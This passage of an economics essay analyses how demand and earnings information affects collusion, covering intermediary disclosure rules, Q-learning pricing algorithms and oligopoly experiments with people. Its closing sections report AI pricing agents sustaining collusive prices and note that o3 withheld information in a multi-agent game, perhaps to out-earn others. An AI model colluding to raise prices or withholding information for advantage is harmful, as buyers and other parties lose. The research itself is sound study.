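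The paper is a preliminary draft, and Zhang calls the proposal a heuristic. The firms in its model have no memory and make no threats, so the model leaves out the kind of collusion that depends most on monitoring. The price-war calculation partly covers that kind. Noise makes false alarms more frequent, which raises a, and real cheating harder to recognise, which lowers b. If a rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and b fell from 0.6 to 0.5, b would be less than twice a, and the two sellers could no longer sustain collusion by reacting to each period's signal, however patient they were.

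Colluding sellers could respond to the noise by averaging over several periods before they punish. If the errors are independent from period to period, they partly cancel out, and an average over 13 periods is about 3.6 times as precise as a single observation. Sellers with δ = 0.95 can tolerate a 13-period delay before punishing, so noise that would prevent collusion based on single observations may not be enough to stop them. Errors that persist from one period to the next would not cancel out, but they would mislead honest sellers for just as long.

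## Knowing the state of demand

Demand information affects collusion even when sellers can see each other's prices perfectly. A seller that knows whether demand is strong or weak can adjust its price to match, which makes collusion more profitable. But it also knows when taking its rival's customers would be most profitable, which makes collusion harder to sustain.

In a numerical example, the two sellers set prices for an identical product that costs nothing to make. At price p, buyers want 10 − p units in a boom and 6 − p in a slump. Booms and slumps are equally likely in every period, whatever happened before. The cheaper seller serves everyone, and sellers that charge the same price split the market. Each sees the other's past prices, and once either has cheated, both set their prices at cost forever and earn nothing.

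If the sellers don't know which state they are in, they do best together by pricing for the average demand, 8 − p. They charge 4 and jointly earn 24 in a boom and 8 in a slump, or 16 on average. If they do know, they can charge 5 in a boom and earn 25, and charge 3 in a slump and earn 9, or 17 on average. Knowing the state is therefore worth 1 per period to them, provided that neither cheats.

### Why sellers cut prices in a boom

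In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) pointed out that the gain from cheating on a collusive agreement depends on demand today, while the loss from being punished depends on average demand in the future. A boom therefore increases the temptation to cheat without increasing the punishment.

Sellers that don't know the state face the same temptation in every period, so they can sustain collusion when δ is at least 1/2, just as they can when demand never changes.

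Now suppose both sellers know the state. In a boom, a cheater earns 25 instead of 12.5, and gives up its half of the average joint profit, 8.5 per period. The boom price of 5 holds only if

12.5 ≤ 8.5 × δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 12.5/21, or about 0.595.

In a slump cheating gains only 4.5, so the boom is what limits them.

Sellers with a δ between 0.5 and 0.595 can still collude if they lower the boom price until cheating no longer pays. Let B be their joint profit in a boom. A cheater gains B/2 and gives up half of the average joint profit, or (9 + B)/4, in each later period. Cheating doesn't pay when

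B/2 ≤ (9 + B)/4 × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to B ≤ 9δ/(2 − 3δ).

At this limit, joint profit averages 9(1 − δ)/(2 − 3δ). It equals 16 when δ is 23/39 (about 0.590), so less patient sellers would earn more if nobody told them the state of demand. At δ = 0.55, for example, they still charge 3 in a slump but can charge only 1.70 in a boom, and their joint profit averages 11.6.

Rotemberg and Saloner call these low prices "price wars," but the sellers cut prices in advance because they all know that a higher price wouldn't hold. Nobody has cheated or is being punished. In Green and Porter's theory, by contrast, price wars follow weak demand that the sellers can't tell apart from cheating.

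The effect is weaker when sellers choose quantities. With the same two states of demand, full collusion requires a δ of 0.62 if the sellers know the state and 0.53 if they don't. Rotemberg and Saloner find that in such a market the price still rises in a boom, but by less than a monopolist's would. Rising marginal costs can also weaken the effect, because a cheater that can't cheaply serve the whole market gains less from a very large boom. With some forms of demand, a boom doesn't increase the temptation to cheat.

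For evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner looked at the railroads that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. The cartel's worst years for price cutting were 1881, 1884 and 1885, also the years with the largest rail shipments. Low prices could have caused the large shipments, so they checked two influences on demand that the railroads didn't control: how long the Great Lakes stayed closed to competing ships, and the size of the national grain harvest. The lakes were closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed for 58 days in both 1883 and 1884, but the harvest was 12% smaller in 1883 than in 1884, when the price war came.

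That is a reasonable fit, but it covers only seven years. Rotemberg and Saloner also found that the real price of American cement tended to fall when the economy grew faster, though they acknowledge that an omitted factor, such as the industry's capacity, might explain this. Later studies have typically found instead that prices move in the same direction as demand, according to *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026).

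### An intermediary that hides the booms

Sugaya and Wolitzky study a market where the sellers can't observe demand but an intermediary can, such as a company that supplies them all with pricing software. The intermediary works for the sellers and chooses in advance a rule for what to tell them. Everything it says is public, and the sellers can ignore the price it recommends.

The most profitable rule is upper censorship, in which the intermediary reveals the state of demand when it is below a cutoff and otherwise says only that it is above the cutoff. The sellers then charge the monopoly price for the demand they expect given this information.

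Hiding booms works better than cutting prices because the sellers' joint profit in any one period has a limit, above which cheating is worthwhile. If their joint profit averages V, a cheater gives up V/2 in every later period, which puts the limit at δV/(1 − δ). When everyone knows that demand is booming, the monopoly profit may exceed this limit, and the sellers then have to cut prices and forgo the excess. In a slump, the monopoly profit is well below the limit. By sending the same signal in booms and in some slumps, the intermediary lowers the monopoly profit that sellers expect to the limit, so they can charge the monopoly price without making cheating worthwhile.

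With only two states, the intermediary always reports a boom as "high". It reports a slump as "low" with probability ρ and as "high" otherwise. Let x be the average of the two demand figures, 10 and 6, that the sellers expect when they hear "high":

x = (10 + 6(1 − ρ))/(2 − ρ), which can be rearranged as ρ = (2x − 16)/(x − 6).

After "high" they charge x/2 and expect to earn x²/4 between them, and after "low" they charge 3 and earn 9. Weighting each by how often the message occurs gives an average joint profit of

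V = 12 + x/2.

Sellers therefore want x to be as large as possible. It can rise until the profit after "high" reaches the limit:

x²/4 = (12 + x/2) × δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.55 this gives x = 8.98, so the intermediary discloses a slump about 66% of the time. The table compares the three rules.

| δ | Joint profit: no disclosure | Full disclosure | Upper censorship | Buyers' surplus: no disclosure | Full disclosure | Upper censorship |
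|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 16 | 11.6 | 16.5 | 10 | 19.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.58 | 16 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 10 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.60 or more | 16 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Below 0.595, upper censorship earns the sellers more than full disclosure and leaves buyers with much less. The sellers would have started a price war if they had received the censored information, and the buyers would have benefited.

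In Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model, demand can take any value within a range. Suppose the 10 or 6 is replaced by a number equally likely to be anything from 6 to 10, and δ is about 0.554. The sellers' best cutoff is then 8. The price rises from 3 to 4 as demand rises from 6 to 8, then jumps to 4.5 and stays there for all higher demand. With full disclosure, the price would rise to about 4.4 and then fall to 2.6 in the strongest boom.

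When demand is between 8 and 9, the price of 4.5 is higher than even a monopolist that knew the demand would charge. The sellers could earn more in those periods if the intermediary told them the actual demand. But the intermediary has to group these periods with those of stronger demand. Otherwise, the sellers would expect demand in the remaining periods to be so high that the price of 4.5 would no longer hold.

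Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under upper censorship, where an intermediary hides the booms, the price in every state of demand is at least as high as under full disclosure. The result also makes the evidence on price wars harder to interpret. Under upper censorship, prices are high and steady when demand is strong and lower when it is weak, which looks more like Green and Porter's theory than Rotemberg and Saloner's.

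Some cartels seem to hide information when cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a Japanese bidding ring, the Kumatori Contractors Cooperative, whose members agreed in advance who would win public building contracts. For the largest project, the director collected every bidder's copy of the detailed plans, which made it harder for the others to estimate the cost and underbid the chosen winner. *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure* reaches a related conclusion about firms that choose what to reveal, such as American carmakers that publish production forecasts. In its model, firms collude by disclosing when demand is low, because cheating then gains them little.

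The upper censorship result depends on the products being identical. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's version with differing products and linear demand, the profit that sellers can sustain keeps growing with demand. The price also keeps rising, though more slowly than a monopolist's, and the intermediary does best by disclosing everything. This seriously limits how well the upper censorship result applies to RealPage, the rental software company whose case prompted the model, because apartments are not identical.

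Limits on production capacity also change the rule. A cheater that can't serve the whole market gains nothing more once demand exceeds its capacity, so a very large boom may be less of a problem than a moderate one. Depending on the numbers, the intermediary may do best to hide either high-demand or low-demand states.

### A signal designed for buyers

A designer that works for buyers can use the same tool for the opposite purpose. Sugaya and Wolitzky find the best rule for buyers under linear demand of the kind used here, assuming that the sellers still collude as profitably as the rule allows. The rule is to send a signal that reveals only whether demand is above or below a cutoff. When the signal is "low", the sellers charge the monopoly price for low demand. When it is "high", they have to charge less than the monopoly price because collusion at that price wouldn't hold.

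With demand between 6 and 10 and δ at about 0.554, the best cutoff for buyers is about 8.6. The table compares this rule with the others.

| What the sellers learn | Price when demand is 6 | Price at 8.5 | Price at 10 | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Everything | 3.00 | 4.25 | 2.60 | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| The exact figure, but only below 8 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 16.3 | 8.2 |
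| Whether demand is above 8.6 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.05 | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Under both rules, sellers learn when demand is high, but the cutoffs differ. The seller-friendly intermediary tells them that demand is above 8, so they expect 9 on average, which is just low enough for the monopoly price to hold. The buyers' designer sets the cutoff at 8.6, which raises the expected demand to 9.3, too high to sustain that price.

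The buyers' designer also doesn't tell sellers where demand falls within the low range. When sellers know exactly how strong demand is, they charge the most when it is strongest, and with this kind of demand buyers lose more from the high prices than they gain from the low ones. Withholding this information also reduces what sellers earn from colluding. They then have less to lose by cheating, so the price after they are told demand is "high" has to be even lower to keep them from cheating.

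The rule works only if the designer knows roughly how patient the sellers are. In the two-state market, sellers can always earn at least 16 on average by holding to the monopoly price, so once δ reaches 25/41, or about 0.61, no message can start a price war. The designer then does best for buyers by saying nothing, which leaves them 10 instead of 8.5. Firms that change prices every day are likely to be far more patient than that. Larger groups are easier to disrupt, because a cheater takes customers from everyone. With ten sellers, full disclosure triggers price cuts when δ is between 0.90 and 0.93, a higher but narrower range.

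The designer must also know what the sellers are uncertain about. If demand is certain but production costs vary, more information can help buyers, even when sellers collude perfectly. Suppose buyers want 12 − p units at price p, and unit cost is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Colluding sellers that know the cost charge 6 when it is low and 8 when it is high, which gives buyers an average surplus of 13. Sellers that don't know the cost charge 7, and buyers get 12.5. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that an intermediary working for the sellers would still hide the states in which they are most tempted to undercut each other, here those with low costs, but that making the intermediary more accurate would benefit buyers.

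### Who controls the forecast

Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), in *Collusion by Algorithm*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that better demand forecasting can, overall, lower prices and leave consumers better off. They too found that accurate forecasts let colluding sellers match prices to demand but make undercutting more tempting when the forecast is high.

In the two-state market, suppose both sellers receive the same forecast, which is right with some probability between one half and one. At δ = 0.55, their joint profit rises with accuracy from 16 to a peak of 16.2, when the forecast is right about 73% of the time. Beyond that, a forecast of high demand makes undercutting too tempting, and profit falls to 11.6 as the forecast becomes perfect. Buyers lose slightly at first, from 10 to 9.7, and then gain a great deal.

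Sugaya and Wolitzky change who controls the forecast without disputing this reasoning. Miklós-Thal and Tucker assume that sellers receive the software's whole forecast. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, an intermediary working for the sellers receives it instead and can withhold whatever would make them cut prices. A more accurate forecast then never hurts the sellers, and if demand is linear and its strength is uncertain, it always hurts the buyers as long as collusion is possible.

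So the milder conclusion may hold where each firm runs its own forecasting software and cannot avoid learning about a boom. It is much less reassuring where competitors all rely on one supplier. Even in the first case, forecasts help buyers by disrupting collusion only if the sellers are neither too patient nor too impatient.

In a later article, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024) say that regulators should worry more about software that just follows a rival's price. They ran a small experiment in which business students played competing sellers for two weeks. Prices were closer to the joint-profit maximum in markets where the students could automate rules such as "match the lowest price" than in markets where they set every price by hand.

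All of this assumes sellers can see one another's prices. If they can't, demand information also helps them tell cheating from weak demand. Publishing demand figures after each period, when it is too late to base prices on them, could therefore help sellers police one another without showing them when to cheat.

Better information doesn't always help such sellers. Martin and Rasch (2022) find that when prices are secret, collusive profits first fall and then rise as forecasts improve. *How Demand Information Can Destabilize a Cartel* gives one reason why information may hurt. Sellers that know demand was weak can avoid a pointless price war, but a cheater may also escape punishment when demand is weak, so the threat of a price war becomes less effective. In some cases, the information prevents collusion that sellers could otherwise sustain.

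### Q-learning sellers reverse the order

The theory assumes that sellers work out when cheating is profitable, but Q-learning algorithms have to learn this by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) tested them in the market with demand of 10 − p or 6 − p. Two algorithms saw the current state of demand and both sellers' previous prices, then each chose one of 11 prices from 0 to 5. Ye ran the market 1,000 times at each of 40 values of δ.

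At moderate values of δ, from about 0.70 to 0.85, the algorithms most often charged less in booms than in slumps, as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect. In theory, this happens only when δ is below 0.583, so the algorithms behaved like much less patient sellers.

At high values of δ, the algorithms should have charged 5 in a boom and 3 in a slump, but most didn't. At δ = 0.96, they settled on one shared price for both states in 49% of runs. That price averaged 2.66 and earned them a joint profit of 13.8, out of a possible 17. In another 28% of runs, both algorithms charged more in booms, but their prices usually differed, so the one with the higher price sold nothing and their joint profit averaged only 11.7.

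In the pairs with a shared price, Ye then forced one seller to undercut the other by the smallest possible amount. This was profitable in 17% of cases when demand was low and 31% when it was high. Cheating was more attractive when demand was high, but the gain usually didn't make up for the punishment that followed. Like Calvano and colleagues' test, this one checks only a single price cut, not the best plan a cheater could follow.

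In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) compared disclosure rules in the same market. Their Q-learning sellers received no information about demand, full information, or a censored signal. They ran each rule 1,000 times at each of 50 values of δ from 0.50 to 0.99. For upper censorship, they also tried nine values of ρ, the probability of disclosing a slump when one occurs.

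In theory, impatient sellers earn more when they know nothing about demand, and patient ones earn more when they know everything. The algorithms showed the opposite pattern, earning more with full disclosure at low values of δ and more with none at high values. In theory, the best value of ρ also rises with patience, but for the algorithms it fell. Impatient algorithms did better when the intermediary revealed more slumps, and patient ones did better when it revealed fewer.

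Upper censorship still beat full disclosure at every value of δ, as the theory predicts. But this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Wang and Ye compare full disclosure with the best of the nine versions of upper censorship at each δ. Those versions range from revealing almost every slump to revealing almost none. Revealing almost none is close to no disclosure, so the best version was likely to do well at high values of δ whether or not the algorithms responded to temptation as the theory assumes.

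### What might explain the reversal

Wang and Ye don't isolate the cause. It can't simply be that the algorithms act as if they were less patient. That would raise the δ at which full disclosure becomes more profitable, but full disclosure would still do better above that δ, not below it.

At high values of δ, a likely explanation is that disclosure gives the algorithms more to learn and coordinate on. With no disclosure, each algorithm has to learn which price to set after each of 121 possible pairs of past prices. Full disclosure raises this to 484 situations, because the algorithm must learn a price for each pair under each combination of past and present demand. Each algorithm makes about 250,000 random choices before it stops experimenting, so on average it randomly tries each price in each situation about 188 times with no disclosure, but only 47 times with full disclosure.

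They also have to coordinate on two prices instead of one, which Ye's results suggest is hard. When demand was always high or always low, the algorithms settled on a single shared price in at least 95% of runs at δ = 0.96. When demand varied and they could see it, they often failed to match each other's prices and rarely gained much from adjusting to demand. These results may not carry over exactly to Wang and Ye's experiment, in which the algorithms also remembered the previous demand signal. Ye notes that adding past demand to the algorithms' memory doesn't stop them colluding, but changes which pricing pattern is most common when they are patient.

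The extra information helped at low values of δ, which needs a different explanation. One possibility is that an algorithm that can see demand can keep its price high in slumps even if it can't in booms. An algorithm that can't tell a slump from a boom can't limit its collusion to slumps. Ye's moderately patient algorithms kept their prices high in slumps but close to the competitive level in booms. They earned almost nothing in booms, but still earned more overall than algorithms that charged one price throughout.

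Wang and Ye found the same reversal in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market, where the two products differ, so it isn't specific to identical products. *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (2024) also reports that uncertainty increased collusion, in a market where Q-learning sellers receive signals about how much customers are willing to pay. But both studies use Q-learning, so neither shows whether other kinds of agents would behave the same way.

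Language-model agents might not. They don't fill in a table of separate estimates for every situation, so having more situations to learn may hardly affect them. A model told that demand is high can also work out, without trial and error, that this is a good time to undercut. But two language models that can't communicate would still have to settle on two prices instead of one.

A regulator that hides demand data could help or hurt buyers, depending on the type of agent. Zhang recommends limiting the precision of demand estimates to weaken collusion, while Wang and Ye warn that limiting information could strengthen it. With patient sellers of the kind the theory describes, hiding the state of demand lowers the sellers' joint profit from 17 to 16 and raises buyers' surplus by 1.5. With patient Q-learning sellers, hiding it raises profits.

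## Knowing what the other agents earn

Knowing what rivals earn can also help or hurt buyers, depending on how agents use the information. Prices fall if agents copy whoever earns the most, and rise if they work out what they could all earn together and aim for that.

Earnings also reveal actions. If a seller learns that its rival earned 20 when the margin was 5, it can tell that the rival produced 4 units. This works even when demand moves the margin unpredictably, because profit divided by margin always equals output. A designer that publishes profits but not output therefore hides very little from sellers with the same costs.

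### Copying whoever earns the most

Suppose two sellers each produce 4 units and earn 16, and then one raises its output to 5. The margin per unit falls from 4 to 3, so that seller earns 15 and its rival earns 12. It earns 1 less than before, but it now looks more successful than its rival. If the rival copies it, both earn 10. The table shows what happens as one seller experiments and the other copies.

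| Outputs | Margin | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 and 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 and 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 7 and 6 | −1 | −7 and −6 |

Both sellers earn the same on each unit, so the larger one earns more whenever the margin is positive. Once total output passes 12, every unit loses money and the smaller seller loses less, so copying the more successful seller brings output back down.

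Copying also breaks up collusion. If both sellers produce 3 and one raises its output to 4, it earns 20 and its rival earns 15, so the rival copies the increase. If both produce 4 and one cuts its output to 3, joint profit rises from 32 to 35, but the seller that cut earns 15 while its rival earns 20, so the rival doesn't copy the cut.

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved this formally. The theorem covers any number of sellers who have the same costs, sell an identical product and choose their output from a fixed list. After each period they all see every seller's output and profit, and each switches to the output that earned the most. With a small probability ε, a seller picks an output at random instead. As ε shrinks towards zero, the market spends almost all its time with the sellers producing equal amounts and the price equal to marginal cost. The sellers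 don't need to know anything about demand or even their own costs.

The proof is short with two sellers. If both produce q and one switches to 6, it earns (6 − q)² more than the other. This is positive for any q other than 6, so one random choice can be enough to bring both sellers to 6. A seller that leaves 6 for q earns (6 − q)² less than the other, so the other doesn't follow it. Both sellers would have to choose at random in the same period to leave 6, and this becomes far rarer than a single random choice as ε shrinks.

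Sellers that care about being ahead end up in the same place without copying anyone. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, point out that firms which maximize their profit relative to their rivals' reach the competitive outcome. In the two-seller market, such a seller maximizes

(q₁ − q₂) × (12 − q₁ − q₂),

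which is largest at q₁ = 6 whatever the other produces. Two sellers of this kind can't collude, because whatever puts one further ahead puts the other further behind. They also avoid the problem of two sellers that maximize total welfare, who have to guess how to split the 12 units.

The effect is smaller when sellers care less about being ahead. If each seller subtracts half of its rival's profit from its own, each produces 4.8 units, the same as if each put a weight of one half on total welfare. An instruction to beat the competition could therefore help buyers as much as an instruction to look after them.

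That depends on there being buyers to benefit. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega-Redondo's result to other games, including those in which agents draw on a common resource. Suppose the two agents are fishing boats instead of sellers, and the value of a boat's catch is q × (12 − Q). The best total is then 6, where the combined catch is worth 36, but copying leads the boats to a total of 12, where the catch is worth nothing.

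The effect of copying also depends on whose earnings the agents see. Suppose a second, separate market has two sellers that still produce 4 and earn 16 each. A seller that sees only its own market copies the rival that earned 15 by producing 5. If it can see both markets, it copies the sellers that earned 16 by producing 4, and the drift towards 12 never starts. A designer who wants copying to lower prices should therefore show agents their direct rivals' results, not a ranking across many markets.

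### Working out the joint maximum

To aim for the joint maximum, a seller has to know what everyone would earn at outputs nobody has tried, so a record of past profits isn't enough. If the sellers are identical and know it, each can use its own profit formula to work out that 3 units each would pay 18.

Colluding is harder when the sellers' costs differ. Suppose the second seller's unit cost is 3 higher than the first's. At the one-shot equilibrium, the first seller produces 5 units and earns 25, and the second produces 2 and earns 4. If the first assumed that their costs were the same, it might aim for 3 units each, but it would then earn only 18. If it knows the second seller's costs, it can see that they would earn 27 and 4.5 by each cutting output by half a unit, to 4.5 and 1.5. Knowing each other's payoffs helps sellers find terms that suit them both, which is one reason a designer might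 hide what it pays each agent from the others.

Copying the top earner is a poor rule in this market. If the second seller copied the first seller's 5 units, it would lose 5.

### Experiments with people

In a 1963 book, Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel compared the two kinds of information. *Extended Optima and Equilibria for Continuous Games, III. Comparison with Bargaining Experiments* (Gates and Westcott, 1981) describes the set-up and reanalyses the data. Each player earned, in cents, 0.04 × own output × (60 − total output). This is the two-seller market with output counted in fifths of a unit, so an output of 20 in the experiment is 4 in that market. If both players choose it, each earns 16 in either version.

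In one version of the game, each player had a table of their own profit for every combination of outputs. In the other, the table also showed the rival's profit. Sixteen pairs played each version for 25 rounds, the first three for practice.

When players knew only their own profits, total output in the 24th round fitted the one-shot equilibrium in 14 of the 16 pairs. When they also knew their rival's profits, the pairs showed no significant preference for the equilibrium, the joint maximum or the competitive total. This is consistent with some players using the extra figures to cooperate and others using them to get ahead. Gates and Westcott suggest a similar explanation, though they also think the figures may just have made the obvious strategy harder to see.

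Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) found a much clearer effect in the published version of their paper. They ran markets of four sellers with similar but not identical products for 40 rounds. Every seller knew the demand and costs and had a calculator that could find the best reply. In half the markets, sellers learned only the average of the others' quantities or prices after each round. In the other half, they also saw what each rival had done and earned. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds, each based on six markets.

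| | Collusive price | One-shot equilibrium | Price if sellers copy the top earner | Result with averages only | Result with each rival's action and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers choose quantities | 151 | 76.5 | 31.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| Sellers choose prices | 151 | 39.3 | 31.8 | 45.2 | 41.3 |

When sellers chose quantities, the individual figures lowered the price by almost a third. Every market with these figures had a higher average output than any market without them. When sellers chose prices, the difference was small and not statistically significant, although the equilibrium was already close to the price that copying predicts. None of the markets came near collusion. The 1998 draft reports a similar effect in quantity markets with identical products, where the extra figures raised total output from 82.6 to 91.6. The equilibrium total was 79.2 and the competitive total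 was 99.

These experiments don't show that better monitoring is harmless. Nothing in the markets was random, so a seller who knew only the average could already tell when someone had stopped colluding. The individual figures showed who had done it and how much they had gained. Such figures would probably have helped collusion more in a market like Stigler's, where sellers can't tell a secret discount from bad luck. Huck and colleagues say that their design can't test his theory directly. Everyone also knew that the game would end after 40 rounds.

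The extra information covered both actions and profits, so these experiments can't separate their effects. In 2002, Theo Offerman, Jan Potters and Joep Sonnemans compared several kinds of feedback in markets of three sellers. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) reports that people who knew just enough to choose a best reply settled at the one-shot equilibrium, and that information on rivals' choices and performance led to more competition. *The Effect of Payoff Tables on Experimental Oligopoly Behavior* (Gürerk and Selten, 2010) reports that when people saw everyone's output and profit, collusion was about as common as the fully competitive outcome. An average would hide this split, which looks a lot like the one in Fouraker and Siegel's results.

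Direct evidence of copying is weaker than the market results suggest. Gürerk and Selten report that in a related four-seller experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, people with full information copied the top earner exactly in only 7.9% of decisions and chose the exact best reply in 1.4%. People may have been trying to get ahead of their rivals without matching anyone's exact choice, which would also raise output.

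The effect seems to survive differences between sellers, even though the theorem doesn't hold when they differ. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that a small difference in fixed costs is enough to make the theorem fail if sellers can adjust output in small enough steps. Suppose one seller in the two-seller market receives a bonus of 1 per period and cuts its output by 0.1. The bonus usually keeps its earnings higher, so the other seller copies the cut, and repeated cuts could bring both down to about 1 unit each. In the long run, the two could end up matching each other at any output level. In simulations of three sellers that mostly copied each other, giving one a cost advantage raised profits by more than 35%.

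Apesteguia and colleagues then tested this with 45 students in groups of three, who saw one another's choices and earnings for 60 rounds but didn't know how choices determined earnings. The equilibrium output was 30 each and the competitive output was 40. Average output was 34.1 when all three had the same costs and 34.7 when one received a bonus worth about 6% of the equilibrium profit. In both cases, the most common choice was 40. This is a strong shift towards competition, but the averages are less than halfway from 30 to 40, short of the complete collapse of prices that the theorem describes.

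### Payoff tables

Experimenters have handed out payoff tables since the 1960s, in studies such as *Collusion in oligopoly* (Dolbear, Lave and Bowman, 1968). Gürerk and Selten tested the effect of the tables themselves. They put 180 students into markets of two, three or four sellers for 100 rounds. Ten markets of each size had a table showing what any choice would earn, and ten did not. Price was 60 minus total output, and production cost nothing. All the students saw everyone's output and profit after each round, and those without a table could have calculated the same earnings themselves.

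The table made collusion start earlier. In the first five rounds, 49% of choices by students with the table were closer to the collusive output than to the other benchmarks, compared with 29% without it. By rounds 61 to 90 the gap had narrowed, and 11 of the 30 markets with the table were collusive, compared with eight of the 30 without it. Among pairs, the gap had closed, with five of ten markets collusive both with and without the table. The largest lasting difference was in markets of three, where the table reduced output by about 20%.

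Gürerk and Selten also counted how often the students followed particular rules exactly. The table shows this count for each rule as a share of the decisions in which the students could have followed it.

| Rule | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the output that would maximize joint profit | 28.6% | 37.4% |
| Copy the top earner | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| Choose the best reply | 7.1% | 8.2% |
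| Produce so much that everyone earns nothing | 5.2% | 3.2% |

The table made best replies easy to find too, but the students rarely chose them. They mostly used it to find the joint maximum.

This helps to explain why copying mattered so much less here than in the experiment of Apesteguia and colleagues. People who don't know how profits arise can learn from little except who is doing well, while people who do know can see that everyone would gain by producing less. Gürerk and Selten cite another finding by Huck, Normann and Oechssler that supports this explanation. Information about demand and costs made markets less competitive, while information about rivals' quantities and profits made them more competitive.

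### From copying to collusion

Most of these experiments lasted 40 to 100 rounds, which is very short for software. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran theirs for 1,200 rounds by cutting each one to four seconds. Their 72 students played in pairs or threes and changed partners after every 400 rounds. They saw everyone's output and profit but didn't know the profit formula.

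Buyers in this market spent 120 in total whatever the price, so the sellers maximized their combined profit by producing as little as the rules allowed, 0.1 each. But each seller in a pair producing 0.1 had a strong incentive to cheat, since cheating once could raise its profit from 69 to about 109. The table shows the median output per seller.

| | Pairs | Threes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive output | 6 | 4 |
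| One-shot equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Joint maximum | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

The first 50 rounds, which took about three minutes, looked just like the earlier experiments. Output then fell below the equilibrium level, and in pairs it came close to the level of full collusion.

Friedman and colleagues attribute this to a change in whom people copied. To see the difference, suppose both sellers in the two-seller market have been producing 4 units and then one changes its output. The table shows what the other does next under three rules.

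| The other seller's rule | If the first moves to 5 | If the first moves to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the top earner | 5 | 4 |
| Match the rival | 5 | 3 |
| Choose the best reply | 3.5 | 4.5 |

A seller that copies the top earner raises its output when its rival produces more but doesn't lower it when its rival produces less, while a seller that matches its rival does both. Friedman and colleagues estimate that people in pairs at first moved about 60% of the way towards a rival that produced more, and hardly at all towards one that produced less. In the last 50 rounds, they moved about a third of the way towards a rival that produced less.

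If a seller expects its rival to match its output, its profit from producing q units is q × (12 − 2q), which is largest at 3 units, the collusive output. Cheating by producing 4 units for one period earns it an extra 2. In the next period it returns to 3 units just as the rival moves up to 4, so it earns 15 instead of 18. Students also tended to keep changing their output in the same direction after their profit rose and to reverse direction after it fell. When two sellers cut output together, both profits rise, so both keep cutting.

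The students never learned to choose best replies, but most of them knew that cheating on full collusion would earn them more. Cooperation also tended to break down near the end of a block, when rivals had little time left to respond. This is good evidence that the students had refrained from cheating because of how their rivals would respond, not merely out of habit.

The rules people ended up with don't use rivals' profits. A seller needs only a rival's output to match that rival, and only its own profit to judge its last change. Seeing rivals' earnings probably encouraged the early competition, and people then stopped relying on those figures. Hiding the figures might have brought collusion sooner, but Friedman and colleagues didn't run a version without them.

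This may not happen in larger markets. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with a more ordinary demand formula and fixed groups. Three of the six pairs kept to the joint maximum, and the other three settled near the equilibrium. None of the six groups of four colluded for long. Their total output fell for about 600 rounds and then stopped falling. It averaged 89 over the last 400 rounds, still above the equilibrium of 79.2.

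For software, the number of rounds probably matters, not the hours that pass. A program that changes its output every hour completes 1,200 rounds in 50 days. A designer who publishes earnings and sees prices fall in the first week could be seeing only the early phase, particularly if each market has just two sellers.

### Which use language models are likely to make

There is little evidence on language-model agents. Fish and colleagues gave their agents the rival's price but not its profit. Bichler and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the rival's price, which is a different question. Yadav and colleagues always hid the other agents' revenues along with other information, so the effect of hiding revenues alone is unknown.

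Their game suggests one way visible earnings could do harm. Sharing information raised the other agents' revenue, so an agent that wanted to earn more than the others had a reason to refuse. This might explain some of o3's withholding, although no one has tested it.

The people who run the agents can also copy one another. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, copying led most users in large groups to give their agents selfish instructions. Welfare fell, as it does for the fishing boats, because the game had no buyers to benefit from the players' selfishness. Among competing sellers, the same copying could lower prices.

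How AI agents respond to seeing each other's earnings probably depends a lot on whether they know how profits arise. A language model that has the profit formula can find the joint maximum without a payoff table or hundreds of rounds of trial and error. If it knows only who earned what, it is more like Friedman and colleagues' students in the first few minutes, when copying the top earner is natural.

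How an agent uses a rival's earnings should also depend on its goal. An agent seeking long-run profit would use them mainly to predict what the rival will do and to find terms that suit both, while an agent trying to finish first would aim to earn more than the rival. Standard Q-learning algorithms do neither because they learn only from their own profit, so a rival's earnings have no effect unless the designer includes them as an input.

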